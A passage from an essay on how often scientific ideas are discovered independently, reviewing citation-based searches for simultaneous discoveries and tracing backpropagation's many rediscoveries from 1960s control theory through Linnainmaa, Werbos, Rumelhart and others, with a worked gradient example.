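Real ideas do differ in this way. In a companion study, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only what scientists could have known before starting work, such as whether the protein occurs in humans and how many earlier papers discussed it. More teams worked on proteins with higher predicted citations. The most popular cluster of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster.

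Stein (2021), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, reports that teams also finished the more promising structures faster and at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing and priority, which suggests that teams worked fast partly because they were competing for credit. People looking for a lost idea might work more slowly if there were little credit to win.

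Other evidence also links duplication to importance. Papers on proteins that several teams worked on independently received an average of 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for papers on proteins with only one team. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists whose work attracted more citations were more likely to have lost a race, even after he allowed for how many papers they had published. Examiners also cite valuable patents more often when rejecting later applications, although a valuable patent may attract more imitators. The protein predictions are the best evidence because they rule out the possibility that duplication itself made the work look important.

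Differences in interest could explain most of the gap between these low averages and the high rates for famous inventions. Under the simple Poisson model, a 2.9% share of multiples corresponds to an average of about 0.06 finders per idea. Potter found more than one success or near-success for 38% of important inventions, which corresponds to an average of about 0.9, or 15 times as many. That difference is plausible given that the most popular proteins attract 50 times as many submissions as the median. Potter also counted efforts that were decades apart, and historians have searched much harder for Edison's rivals than for those of an ordinary patent holder. Both would widen the gap even if famous inventions had no more people pursuing them.

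Clancy concludes that the main trunk of scientific knowledge would grow back but many of its branches and twigs would not. The ideas most at risk are those that become important but don't look important beforehand, because few people pursue them. If one researcher gives up on such an idea, it could stay lost for decades, however important it would have become.

### Searching citation records for simultaneous breakthroughs

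Recent studies have used citation records to search for multiples among millions of papers. Li and colleagues selected theirs with the disruption index,

*D* = (*N*ᵢ − *N*ⱼ) / (*N*ᵢ + *N*ⱼ + *N*ₖ),

where *N*ᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *N*ⱼ is the number that cite both, and *N*ₖ is the number that cite only its references. Li and colleagues take a high *D* as a sign that the paper has displaced its most-cited reference, which is why they treat papers that share this reference as multiples.

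In support of this, they show that papers with a high *D* share a field with their most-cited reference 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% for random pairs. But the fields are as broad as molecular biology, so two papers can share one without making the same discovery. One of their own examples is a 1998 paper by Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz, which presented a mathematical model of "small-world" networks, where short chains connect almost everyone. By this measure, it displaced Stanley Milgram's 1967 study of chains of acquaintances. Any other disruptive paper that cited Milgram's study as its main source would count as a twin of Watts and Strogatz's, whatever it discovered.

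The disruption index can also hide real twins. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, showed that if one twin paper cites the other, that citation can move the citing paper's *D* from its maximum of 1 to its minimum of −1. The cited twin becomes one of the citing paper's references, so every later paper that cites both counts toward *N*ⱼ instead of *N*ᵢ. In November 1974, for example, two teams announced the discovery of the J/ψ meson in the same journal issue, and each cited the other. Their papers have *D* values of −0.11 and −0.64. Without the mutual citations, the values would have been 0.085 and 0.80. Li and colleagues accepted only papers with a *D* above 0.2, so by these values they would have missed both.

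Kim and colleagues instead trained a model to place every paper in a space where papers with similar citation histories lie close together. The model takes many random walks through the citation network, moving from each paper to one it cites. It uses these walks to learn two vectors (lists of numbers) for each paper. The "past" vector reflects the work the paper builds on, and the "future" vector reflects later work that builds on the paper. If two papers contain the same discovery, later researchers should use them in similar ways, so their future vectors should point in nearly the same direction.

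Kim and colleagues applied this method to 332,518 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. They found 18,417 pairs of papers from the same year whose future vectors were closest to each other. They examined the 80 papers with more than 300 citations. Of these, 34 had an independent twin that the authors acknowledged. Another 30 belonged to sets in which the same authors had spread one discovery over several papers, and the remaining 16 were not simultaneous discoveries.

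The method is good at finding candidates, but it doesn't give a duplication rate for physics. There is little reason to think 34 out of 80 is typical, because papers with over 300 citations are exceptionally important and the model has much more information about them than about papers with a few citations. If it were typical, almost 5% of the papers would have an independent twin.

### Counts for machine learning

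Li and colleagues' main database excludes conference papers, but machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) applied Kim and colleagues' method to 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The model produced future vectors for 22,302 of them. Among these, 483,809 pairs of papers from the same year had vectors with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, meaning the vectors pointed in nearly the same direction.

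Almost all of these pairs were false matches. One of the two best matches paired a paper on representing networks with one on least-squares regression, a standard method for fitting data. Huang removed pairs that shared an author, which left 482,850. Requiring each paper to have at least three citations from other ICLR submissions left 334, and requiring both to belong to an identifiable topic left 162. Only 4 of those were on the same topic.

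Huang then checked the pairs against the citation record. A pair passed if neither paper cited the other and at least a fifth of the papers citing the less-cited one cited both. Of the 162 pairs, 115 passed, but almost all of these were on different topics. One of the 80 best matches was a same-topic pair, which Huang describes as the first confirmed simultaneous discovery at ICLR. One paper in that pair is about learning which measurements matter when a robot fits objects together, and the other introduces a benchmark for safe manipulation with robotic hands. Judging by their titles, they are separate contributions to the same subfield rather than the same discovery.

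This procedure would miss many well-known twins because it rejects any pair in which one paper cites the other. It would reject the J/ψ papers. It would also reject the papers in which Peter Higgs and the team of François Englert and Robert Brout separately explained why some particles have mass, since Higgs cited the other paper. Kim and colleagues used both pairs to show that their method works. In machine learning, three ICLR papers from 2023 introduced flow matching, rectified flow and stochastic interpolants, which are closely related ways of training models to generate images and other data. They appeared at the right conference in the same year, but the flow matching paper cites the other two as concurrent work, so the procedure would not pair it with either.

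The data also leave out other twins. Both papers must be ICLR submissions, although machine learning has several other leading conferences. Huang's clustering could not assign about a third of submissions to a topic. Of the 24,900 rejected submissions, 71% never reappeared on a preprint server or anywhere else the study could trace. A paper rejected because somebody had just published the same idea was probably among those that never reappeared.

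Huang concludes that simultaneous discoveries are an order of magnitude rarer in AI than in physics, but the data do not support this comparison. Kim and colleagues never estimated how common such discoveries are in physics, and they took each paper's closest match as a candidate, whereas Huang took every pair above a threshold. The model is also unstable. When Huang ran two versions of the procedure on the same citation data, their rankings of how disruptive each paper was were almost unrelated, so a new run might well produce different candidate pairs.

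One of Huang's explanations for the low count is still plausible. AI researchers usually post papers online months before a conference, so a second team often sees the first team's work in time to cite it. Two discoveries that might have been simultaneous then become one discovery and a follow-up. If this is right, a low count of twins in machine learning mostly reflects how quickly researchers learn of each other's work. It would be weak evidence of how many people were close to the idea, and if the method had vanished, there would be no preprint to stop them from continuing.

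### More passages with the same idea

*More of the same?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) suggests that duplication has recently become much more common. It covers papers from 2015 to 2025 in eight fields, including machine learning, medicine and astrophysics. For each field and year, Doron-Arad and Mossel compared 300 papers, passage by passage, with 3,000 papers from the previous five years. Because the number of comparison papers stayed fixed, growth in the literature could not by itself produce more matches.

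The average share of a paper's text that matched earlier work rose from 0.43% in 2015–2020 to 1.34% in 2025, when about a quarter of papers had at least one match. Two passages of about 160 words matched if a language model rated them close in meaning and they shared at least six specialized terms. The count excluded passages that shared five identical words in a row and pairs of papers with an author in common.

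Doron-Arad and Mossel tested whether matching passages also expressed the same idea. They used one AI model to reduce each passage to a statement of at most 20 words and another to compare the statements. The second model classified 614 of 9,943 pairs as essentially the same. There were 139 such pairs in 2025, 5.38 times the yearly average of about 26 in 2015–2020.

The increase could come from paraphrased copying, but not from word-for-word copying, which the rule about five identical words excludes. Only about 5% of the matching papers had a detectable citation to the earlier one, and nearly all the growth came from pairs without one. But authors who reach the same conclusion independently don't cite each other either, so the missing citations are consistent with both paraphrased copying and independent work.

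AI-written text probably accounts for much of the recent rise. Language models tend to use conventional phrasing, and the steepest increase came as scientists adopted them. They are unlikely to account for all of it, because the increase best fits a start date of 2021, before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Doron-Arad and Mossel consider AI a plausible contributor but do not claim to have shown that it caused the trend.

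Papers have become more similar to their nearest neighbors since the 1960s, but this may be largely because fields have grown. *The survival of scientific stylization* (Shu and Pan, 2023) measured how far each of 58 million papers lay from the five most similar papers in the same field and year. The average distance fell from 0.613 in the 1960s to 0.427 in the 2010s. However, the study compared each paper with all the others in its field, and in a growing field the nearest neighbors get closer even if nobody's habits change. Doron-Arad and Mossel removed that effect and found similarity roughly flat from 2015 to 2020.

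Even if passages really did converge in what they say, that might not mean more duplicate discoveries. Doron-Arad and Mossel illustrate a same-idea match with two invented passages that both explain how astronomers study a distant planet's atmosphere as it crosses its star. Many papers on the subject would include this background, and two that did could report entirely different findings. The comparison also includes only pairs whose wording is already similar. The number of matching pairs of papers rose about 4.5-fold between 2015 and 2025, so the rise in similar wording could account for most of the 5.38-fold rise in shared ideas.

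Machine learning papers followed the general pattern. Their share of matching text rose 3.4-fold between 2015–2020 and 2025, or 2.8-fold after Doron-Arad and Mossel removed generic passages about the field's methods. Those passages therefore explain some of the similarity but not most of the increase. Finding out whether researchers are duplicating more discoveries would require comparing the main contributions of whole papers, which Doron-Arad and Mossel leave to future work.

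## Backpropagation and the people who found it separately

The discoverers of backpropagation worked in control theory, chemical engineering, numerical analysis, computer science and psychology. The earliest and latest versions are 27 years apart. Many of the discoverers did not cite one another, so counting duplicates from citation records would miss most of them. Whether they all found the same thing depends on what exactly the algorithm does.

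### A network with two weights

Take a network with one input *x*, one hidden unit and one output *y*:

*y* = *w*₂ · σ(*w*₁ · *x*).

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*a*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Let *x* = 1, *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 2, and suppose the output should be 0. The error is *E* = *y*² / 2.

The forward pass runs the network and keeps every intermediate value:

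- The hidden unit receives *a* = *w*₁ · *x* = 0.
- It puts out *h* = σ(0) = 0.5.
- The output is *y* = 2 × 0.5 = 1.
- The error is *E* = 0.5.

The backward pass starts at the error and works out how much *E* would change if each earlier value changed slightly:

- For the output, ∂*E*/∂*y* = *y* = 1.
- For the second weight, ∂*E*/∂*w*₂ = 1 × *h* = **0.5**.
- For the hidden unit's output, ∂*E*/∂*h* = 1 × *w*₂ = 2.
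- For the hidden unit's input, ∂*E*/∂*a* = 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, because the logistic curve has a slope of 0.25 at zero.
- For the first weight, ∂*E*/∂*w*₁ = 0.5 × *x* = **0.5**.

Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 then lowers both weights by 0.05, to −0.05 and 1.95. With these weights the output is about 0.951 and the error falls from 0.5 to about 0.452.

Both gradients depend on ∂*E*/∂*y*, but the backward pass computes it only once. Reusing results saves almost nothing with two weights, but it saves nearly all the computation in a deep network. Suppose a network has ten hidden layers of ten units, and every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. Ten billion paths then lead from a single input to the output. Multiplying the slopes along each path and adding up the products would give the effect of the input. The backward pass gets the same answer using each of the network's roughly 900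 connections once, because it combines all the paths that lead onward from a unit into one number before it moves back a layer.

The chain rule, which Leibniz wrote down in 1676, is the formula for the slope of one function applied to another. In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, the computer scientist Schmidhuber (2022) describes backpropagation as the efficient way to apply this rule to a big network. He disagrees with people who say that backpropagation is just the chain rule, because there are also many inefficient ways to apply it.

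### The general rule and its cost

Reverse-mode differentiation extends the same procedure to any program built from differentiable steps. The program runs forward and records each elementary operation, such as an addition or a sine. Call the recorded values *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, and write *ū*ⱼ for the slope of the final result with respect to *u*ⱼ, which mathematicians call its adjoint. The adjoint of the final result is 1. The others follow, from last to first, by the rule

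*ū*ⱼ = Σᵢ *ū*ᵢ · ∂*u*ᵢ/∂*u*ⱼ,

where the sum covers every value *u*ᵢ that the program computed directly from *u*ⱼ.

When a variable affects the output in more than one way, backpropagation adds the contributions. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, work through the example *y* = ln *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ − sin *x*₂ at *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 5, where one backward pass computes the adjoints of both variables. The variable *x*₂ affects *y* through the product and the sine, so its adjoint is 2 − cos 5, or about 1.716. The variable *x*₁ affects *y* through the logarithm and the product, so its adjoint is 1/2 + 5 = 5.5.

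In a layered network, let δⱼ be the slope of the error with respect to the total input *a*ⱼ of unit *j*. The general rule then becomes

δⱼ = σ′(*a*ⱼ) · Σₖ *w*ₖⱼ δₖ,

where *w*ₖⱼ is the weight from unit *j* to unit *k* in the next layer. The gradient for a weight leading into unit *j* is δⱼ times the output of the unit it comes from.

The whole gradient takes only a small multiple of the computation in one forward run, because each forward operation adds a fixed amount of work to the backward pass. If the program multiplies *a* by *b*, the backward pass multiplies the adjoint of the product by *b* to get the contribution to *a*'s adjoint, and by *a* to get the contribution to *b*'s. Each forward multiplication therefore adds two backward ones, however many weights the network has. The mathematician Griewank (2012) calls this the cheap gradient principle in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of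 Differentiation?*. Baydin and colleagues report that the gradient is guaranteed to take at most six times the computation of the original program, and typically takes two to three times as much.

Finite differences, which nudges one weight at a time, needs *n* + 1 runs for *n* weights, including one run with no nudge. Forward-mode differentiation avoids the inaccuracy of nudging but still needs a separate pass for each weight. The advantage of going backward depends on having a single final number, which in training is the network's error. Griewank notes that a program with *m* outputs can need *m* times as much backward work.

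The main drawback of backpropagation is its memory use. The backward pass uses the intermediate values in the reverse of the order in which the program computed them, and the simplest solution is to store them all. A program can also store only some of them, called checkpoints, and recompute the rest as needed.

A method can reasonably be treated as equivalent to backpropagation if it finds all the slopes in one backward pass, using an amount of computation that stays a small multiple of the forward run's. Using gradient descent on a network with several layers is not enough, and neither is sending errors backward by rule of thumb. Frank Rosenblatt, who built early learning machines called perceptrons, wrote of "back-propagating" errors in 1962, but he used makeshift rules to assign errors to the hidden units and did not calculate slopes.

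### Control theory and the adjoint method

The earliest known versions come from optimal control, the mathematics of choosing a series of actions, such as a rocket's thrust at each moment, to get the best final result. Let *s*ₜ be the state of the system at time *t* and *c*ₜ the control. The next state is *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *c*ₜ), and the final state determines a cost *J*. The adjoint method computes the sensitivity λₜ of the cost to the state at each time, starting from the end:

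λₜ = λₜ₊₁ · ∂*f*/∂*s*ₜ and ∂*J*/∂*c*ₜ = λₜ₊₁ · ∂*f*/∂*c*ₜ.

If a vehicle moves without friction, an extra meter per second adds ten meters to its final position when ten seconds remain, and twenty meters when twenty seconds remain. The final position's sensitivity to speed therefore grows as the calculation moves back in time.

These equations become backpropagation when layers replace time steps and weights replace controls. In the two-weight network, *h* is the state after the first step and *y* is the state after the second. Their sensitivities are 2 and 1, and each weight gets a slope of 0.5, as before. *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure* (Dreyfus, 1990) showed that the match is exact. Joining all the training examples into a single large network, with one output for each example, makes training a standard control problem with gradient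 formulas from the early 1960s.

Henry Kelley published such a method in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961, and the procedure is named after both. Dreyfus simplified the derivation in 1962, using only the chain rule. Lev Pontryagin's group in Moscow had meanwhile developed the maximum principle, a condition that the best series of actions must satisfy. Baydin and colleagues describe this principle as the essence of reverse mode in continuous time. Kelley, Bryson and Dreyfus wrote about the same class of problems within two years of one another, and without evidence that the three reached the method separately, it is safer to count their work as one discovery.

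Schmidhuber regards these control methods only as a precursor of backpropagation. They passed slopes from each stage to the one before it, using complete tables of derivatives. They did not handle links that skip stages or save work when most of the possible links were missing. But ordinary layered networks have no links that skip stages, and in networks that do, an engineer can carry the earlier value along as part of the state. In *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014), Schmidhuber allowed that the missing refinements may have seemed obvious to the people who developed these methods. If methods count as the same when they do the same job with similar resources, the control version is the same as backpropagation for layered networks and a related but less efficient method for sparse or irregular ones.

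### Rounding errors, chemical plants and compilers

Seppo Linnainmaa, a student at the University of Helsinki, was studying rounding errors. A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits, so every operation adds a small error, and he wanted to know how much each of these errors affects the final result. If step *i* introduces an error δᵢ, the result changes by approximately

Σᵢ *ū*ᵢ δᵢ,

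where the *ū*ᵢ are the adjoints of the general rule. In the two-weight network, for instance, an error of 0.001 in *h* changes *E* by about 0.002. Linnainmaa needed all the *ū*ᵢ at once, and he realized that he could compute them by going backward.

Seppo Linnainmaa told Griewank that the idea came to him one afternoon in 1970 in a Copenhagen park. Students from Helsinki had to travel to Copenhagen to use a computer big enough for heavy jobs. He included the idea and a working program in his master's thesis that year, and published some of the results in English in 1976. His method is equivalent to modern reverse mode because it covers any arrangement of operations, including links that skip steps. He did not present it as an efficient way to compute gradients, and he did not mention neural networks.

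There is good evidence that Linnainmaa found the backward rule independently. He was working on a different problem from the control engineers, and the rule follows naturally from it. He had taken courses in optimization, but according to Griewank the subject did not particularly interest him. Much of this evidence comes from what Linnainmaa remembered some forty years later, though his thesis establishes the date.

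Linnainmaa may not have been the first to find the general method. Griewank writes that the chemical engineer Ostrovskii had discovered it about five years earlier and used it on models of chemical processes. Ostrovskii and two colleagues published it in 1971. If the earlier date is right, Ostrovskii could not have learned it from Linnainmaa, but he could have learned the principle from control theory. Models of chemical plants describe how a system changes over time, as control problems do, and Ostrovskii worked in the Soviet Union, where Pontryagin's results were well known.

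Other engineers borrowed the adjoint method openly. Gary Hachtel and colleagues used the backward equation of control theory to optimize electronic circuits, and weather forecasters used adjoints to fit their models to observations. These were new uses of a known idea, so they should not count as further discoveries.

Bernt Speelpenning came to reverse mode from compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. According to Griewank, Speelpenning's adviser asked for software that would automatically write efficient code for the tables of derivatives used in solving certain differential equations. Speelpenning's 1980 thesis describes a program that takes ordinary code and produces a reverse-mode version of it. Baydin and colleagues credit him with the first truly automatic implementation. He reached the method by his own route, but Linnainmaa's English article had appeared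 four years earlier in a neighboring part of numerical computing, and there is no direct testimony about whether Speelpenning had seen it.

In 1983 Walter Baur and Volker Strassen reached the same result in algebraic complexity theory, which studies how many arithmetic operations a calculation requires. They considered functions built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and showed how to get all the slopes with relatively few operations. Many computer scientists still know reverse mode as the Baur–Strassen method. Their version does not cover functions such as sines or the logistic curve, though extending it requires only the slope of each new function. Their question was again very different from those of earlier discoverers, which is some evidence that they worked independently, but an account of how they found the answer would be stronger evidence.

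Griewank himself rediscovered the method in the summer of 1987, soon after arriving at Argonne National Laboratory. His colleague Jorge Moré challenged him to name a function whose gradient would take much more computation than the function itself. No such function exists, and looking for one would lead a mathematician toward the proof.

Griewank's discovery was only partly independent. He worked out the method, but Moré's challenge contained a strong hint that gradients could be calculated with little computation. The optimization researcher Philip Wolfe had also published the principle in 1982, writing that a gradient usually takes about 1.5 times as much computation as the function, not *n* + 1 times. By 1987 backpropagation was already famous among neural network researchers. Griewank's experience resembles that of Simon's lunch guests, who found Planck's formula quickly once someone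 had told them what to look for.

### Werbos

Paul Werbos started out wanting to turn Sigmund Freud's theory of the mind into mathematics. In Freud's account, as Werbos describes it, if *A* causes *B*, a forward association develops from *A* to *B*. If *B* then acquires an emotional charge, some of it flows back to *A* in proportion to the charge on *B* and the strength of the association. Replacing charges with adjoints and associations with slopes gives the backward rule, *ū*_A = *ū*_B · ∂*B*/∂*A*. Werbos dates his first article on the Freudian idea to 1968 and the complete method to 1971 or 1972.

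In his 1974 Harvard thesis, Werbos called the method "dynamic feedback" and applied it to a political scientist's model of nationalism, after his committee had resisted earlier versions. In 1981 he presented a paper that explicitly proposed training neural networks this way, which Schmidhuber identifies as the first specific application to them. In *Backpropagation Through Time*, Werbos defines backpropagation as a way to calculate exact derivatives in any large system of differentiable parts, whether or not the system is a neural network.

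It is less clear how independently Werbos worked. He had studied decision and control as a minor subject for his master's degree. His thesis committee included Yu-Chi Ho, who had written a 1969 textbook on optimal control with Bryson that contains the adjoint method. The thesis cited control theory, and Werbos later wrote that he could have derived his method from it but had found a direct proof easier (quoted in Olazaran, 1991, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*).

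Werbos's connection to Ho does not show that Ho gave him the idea. In a 1993 interview, Werbos recalled that Ho had doubted the method would work, which would be odd if Ho had recognized it from his own textbook. Werbos found it amusing that people now credited Ho with inventing it. His account is plausible, but his work is best described as an original derivation by someone trained in a field that already had the adjoint method. He may well have been the first to see that the adjoint method could train a multilayer network.

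### Rumelhart, Parker and LeCun

The psychologist David Rumelhart reached backpropagation in 1982 by extending Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff's "delta rule" for training networks, which dates from around 1960. The delta rule changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the input that the weight carries. It works for a single layer, where the desired output of each unit is known. Rumelhart wanted a version for networks with hidden units, which have no known desired output. He first treated the units as linear, with each passing on its weighted sum, and computed the derivatives. He then replaced the linear units with smooth S-shaped ones. He called the result the generalized delta rule and only afterward recognized it as gradient descent on the squared error.

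Rumelhart had read Rosenblatt's work, so he already knew the idea of sending error signals backward. He added a principled way to calculate them. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), which he published in *Nature* with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, describes the method as "a new learning procedure".

Werbos suspected that his work had reached Rumelhart's group indirectly. He told Olazaran that in about 1981 he had given Charles Smith, a mathematician then at MIT, a flow chart showing how to combine multilayer networks with his derivatives. Smith went on to the System Development Foundation, which helped pay for the group's research. Werbos also remembered a party in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a stranger told him about a technique called "continuous feedback" that could find all the derivatives of a complicated system in one pass. The stranger was apparently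 describing Werbos's thesis. Rumelhart firmly denied that Werbos's work had reached his group, and said he had never heard of Werbos until well after the group had published.

Olazaran leaves the matter open because so much of what scientists tell one another goes unrecorded, but the evidence favors Rumelhart having found the method independently. Werbos had shown that his idea could have reached Rumelhart, but not that it did, and he said he was not accusing anyone of plagiarism. Rumelhart also described specifically how he got to the method from the delta rule, without drawing on Freud or Werbos's proof. Even if he had heard the rumor from the party, he would have learned only that such a method was possible, not how it worked.

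David Parker and Yann LeCun found versions of the method at about the same time. Parker described his in a 1985 MIT report. Baydin and colleagues list it as a reinvention and say that Rumelhart's group learned of it only after making their own discovery. They also credit Parker with finding Werbos's neglected work. Parker's independence from Werbos is slightly uncertain, because his report came from an MIT center for computational research in economics, and Olazaran places Werbos at a similarly named MIT center in 1981. They may have had colleagues in common, though nothing shows that Parker knew of the method before he derived it.

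LeCun published his version in France in 1985 and in an English paper in 1986. The main doubt is whether it was the same method as backpropagation. The English paper's title refers to a "threshold" network, and threshold units normally jump between two values, so they have no useful slope to pass backward. His first version may have been only a close relative of backpropagation. By 1988 he was deriving the standard method and noting how closely some control theory algorithms resembled it. He thought Pontryagin, among others, could be credited with the discovery, and he described the later proposal for neural networks as independent.

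### Amari and the Soviet claims

In 1967, the Japanese mathematician Shun'ichi Amari proposed training all the layers of a network together by gradient descent. Schmidhuber reports that Amari and his student Saito did this with a five-layer network that had two trainable layers and formed useful internal representations. If so, Amari applied gradient descent to hidden units well before anyone else on this list.

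Gradient descent requires slopes but works with any method of computing them. Schmidhuber credits Amari with deep learning by gradient descent but not with backpropagation, which he notes is generally more efficient. With only two trainable layers the difference is slight, since working out the slopes by hand takes much the same arithmetic as a backward pass. Amari therefore had the application and perhaps a small case of the algorithm, but it is unclear whether he had the general method. Rumelhart gave him more credit, saying he believed Amari had made the discovery too but had not done anything with it.

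Russian accounts make similar claims for Alexander Galushkin, who published a book on multilayer pattern recognition in 1974, and for Sergey Bartsev and Vladimir Okhonin, who described a method for training networks in 1986. Griewank's survey includes neither claim, though it covers other Soviet work, including a 1984 paper by Kim, Nesterov and colleagues on how much computation gradients require. It is best to leave these claims out of the count until someone has confirmed from the original texts that the three researchers computed all the slopes in one backward pass, and did not just use gradient descent.

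### Comparing the discoveries

The table grades each discovery. The dates are those of the idea where someone has recorded them, followed by publication where that came later.

| Who | When | Problem | Applied to neural networks? | Same method? | Evidence of independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley, Bryson, Dreyfus | 1960–62 | Optimal control | Not at the time | Yes, for layered networks | Strong: earliest known versions |
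| Ostrovskii and colleagues | About 1965; 1971 | Chemical process models | No | Yes | Moderate: control theory is a possible source |
| Amari | 1967 | Training multilayer networks | Yes | Partly | Unclear |
| Linnainmaa | 1970 | Rounding errors | No | Yes | Strong: unrelated problem and a recorded route |
| Werbos | 1971–72; 1974 | Modeling the mind | Yes, in print from 1981 | Yes | Moderate: own derivation, but training in control |
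| Speelpenning | 1980 | Automatic derivative code | No | Yes | Moderate: own route, but related work in print |
| Rumelhart | 1982; 1986 | Training hidden units | Yes | Yes | Strong: detailed route, denied knowing earlier work |
| Baur and Strassen | 1983 | Counting arithmetic operations | No | Yes, for arithmetic | Moderate: unrelated problem, but no recorded route |
| Parker | 1985 | Training hidden units | Yes | Yes | Moderate: possible link to Werbos |
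| LeCun | 1985–86 | Training hidden units | Yes | Probably close | Moderate: separate publication in France |
| Griewank | 1987 | Cost of gradients | No | Yes | Weak: had a hint that it was possible |

Two people can reach an idea independently of each other while both drawing on a third person's work. Rumelhart seems not to have drawn on Werbos, but both knew Rosenblatt's or Widrow's earlier networks or the research that grew out of them. Those networks helped define the problem they were trying to solve. Linnainmaa and Rumelhart worked on different problems in different fields, which makes them the most convincing pair of independent discoverers in the table.

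### The priority dispute

Hinton's share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics brought the argument over credit back into the news. Fortune (2024) reported criticism from Schmidhuber and others that the prize had overlooked earlier work by Werbos and Amari. Hinton had already confirmed in a 2018 interview, cited in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), that many people had invented backpropagation independently before his 1986 paper. Synced (2020) quoted him as saying that press reports crediting him with the invention were "completely wrong".

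The remaining disagreement is mostly about which event deserves credit. Schmidhuber credits Linnainmaa with first publishing the general, efficient algorithm, in 1970, and Werbos with first applying it to neural networks, in 1982. He describes the work by Rumelhart's group as an experimental analysis showing that a known method could produce useful representations in hidden units. He also complains that several researchers who "re-published" backpropagation in the 1980s did not cite earlier work, even in later surveys.

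Schmidhuber's dates are useful, and he admits that his own role in the field could look like a conflict of interest. But "re-published" could mean either copying or independent rediscovery, and only independent rediscovery adds to the count of discoveries. For measuring how often people find an idea, an independent rediscovery is as informative as the first discovery. Failing to cite the earlier work in later surveys, after learning of it, is a matter of fairness and doesn't change whether the rediscovery was independent.

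Rumelhart said in a 1995 interview that there had been "at least three and maybe more" independent discoveries of backpropagation. He mentioned Werbos, Amari and the control theory of the 1960s, and conceded that his group might have done better scholarship. He argued, however, that the others had not done much with the method, whereas his group had realized what it could do. His group can reasonably claim credit for demonstrating the method and getting it adopted, but not for deriving it first.

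Griewank takes the widest view, describing "many incarnations" of one technique that people in various fields have suggested since the late 1960s, if not earlier. He counts his own work among the rediscoveries. He calls reverse mode a discrete analogue of Pontryagin's principle. His account includes people whom a history of neural networks would leave out, such as Speelpenning, Baur and Strassen. However, his article is brief, and for most of these people it gives the problem they were working on but not what they had read.

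Olazaran argues that looking for similarities between backpropagation and control theory does not help explain how backpropagation developed unless someone used the earlier ideas. That is true for tracing influence, but for measuring rediscovery, the similarities matter most when nobody used the earlier ideas, because the later discoverers then had to find the method themselves.

### How many times was it found?

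A strict count would require a method that finds all the derivatives in one efficient backward pass, a document that fixes the date, and specific evidence that the discoverer did not get the idea or a strong hint of it from someone else. Three discoveries meet this standard: control theory in the early 1960s, Linnainmaa in 1970 and Rumelhart in the 1980s. Rumelhart also counted "at least three", but he was counting different people. Someone who agrees with Schmidhuber that the control methods were only a precursor would count two.

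A loose count would include everyone who produced the method, or a closely related one, apparently without copying it. This adds Ostrovskii, Werbos, Speelpenning, Baur and Strassen, Parker, LeCun and Griewank, for a total of ten. It counts each team once and leaves out Amari. Including him would make eleven, and treating Pontryagin's group as separate from the American control theorists would make twelve. The Soviet claims could raise the total further, but evidence that Parker had heard of Werbos, or that Speelpenning had read Linnainmaa, would lower it.

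Of the ten, only Werbos, Rumelhart, Parker and LeCun were trying to train neural networks. The other six wanted to compute gradients efficiently for other purposes. The loose count therefore includes every derivation of the method, and it greatly overstates how often someone found a way to train a network. Even as a count of derivations, it may be incomplete. Robert Hecht-Nielsen, another neural network researcher, wrote in 1991 that the earliest version of backpropagation had probably not yet been found.

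## Why backpropagation came late and was often ignored

By 1962 all the parts of backpropagation were in print: the chain rule, the adjoint method, and the gradient descent rule that Widrow and Hoff used to train a single layer of weights. Widrow and Lehr (1990) write in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* that the idea of sending errors backward through a nonlinear system had existed in the calculus of variations for centuries. J. K. Hawkins had already noted in a 1961 review that networks with several layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had a general way to train the intermediate layers.

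Yet about a decade passed before Werbos derived the method for networks, around 1971 (less if Amari's 1967 work counts). Few other researchers took it up until 1986, and it did not dominate machine learning until after 2012, about four decades after Werbos derived it. The delay in deriving the method and the delay in adopting it need separate explanations, because a cause such as slow computers could explain only one of them.

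### Neurons that only switch on or off

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a mathematical neuron that outputs 0 when its total input is below a threshold and 1 when it is above. Most early networks used units of this kind, partly because they are easier to compute than smooth units.

A step like this has no useful slope. If the threshold is 0 and the input rises from −0.30 to −0.29, the output stays at 0, so the slope is zero. The slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the output jumps and has no slope. Backpropagation multiplies slopes together, so step units in the hidden layer give every first-layer weight a gradient of zero, however wrong the network's answer is.

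Rosenblatt usually avoided the problem by wiring the first layer at random, freezing it, and training only the second layer, where he knew the desired outputs. In 1962 he tried to train both layers, using his makeshift rules for sending errors backward. Learning became unstable unless the first layer changed much more slowly than the second, and he had no theory to predict how well such a system would learn.

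Widrow and Hoff came closer. Their unit also had a threshold, but their delta rule measured the error on the weighted sum, before the threshold was applied, so the error had a slope. The rule still could not train hidden units, because they have no known target. In the group's two-layer network, the second layer was fixed, for instance as a majority vote. When the vote was wrong, the machine adjusted the hidden units that were closest to switching sides. Widrow later recalled that his group repeatedly tried to train both layers and could not imagine how to do it. A third group, at the Stanford Research Institute, also failed, and its leader, Charles Rosen, said that everybody there knew how critical the problem was.

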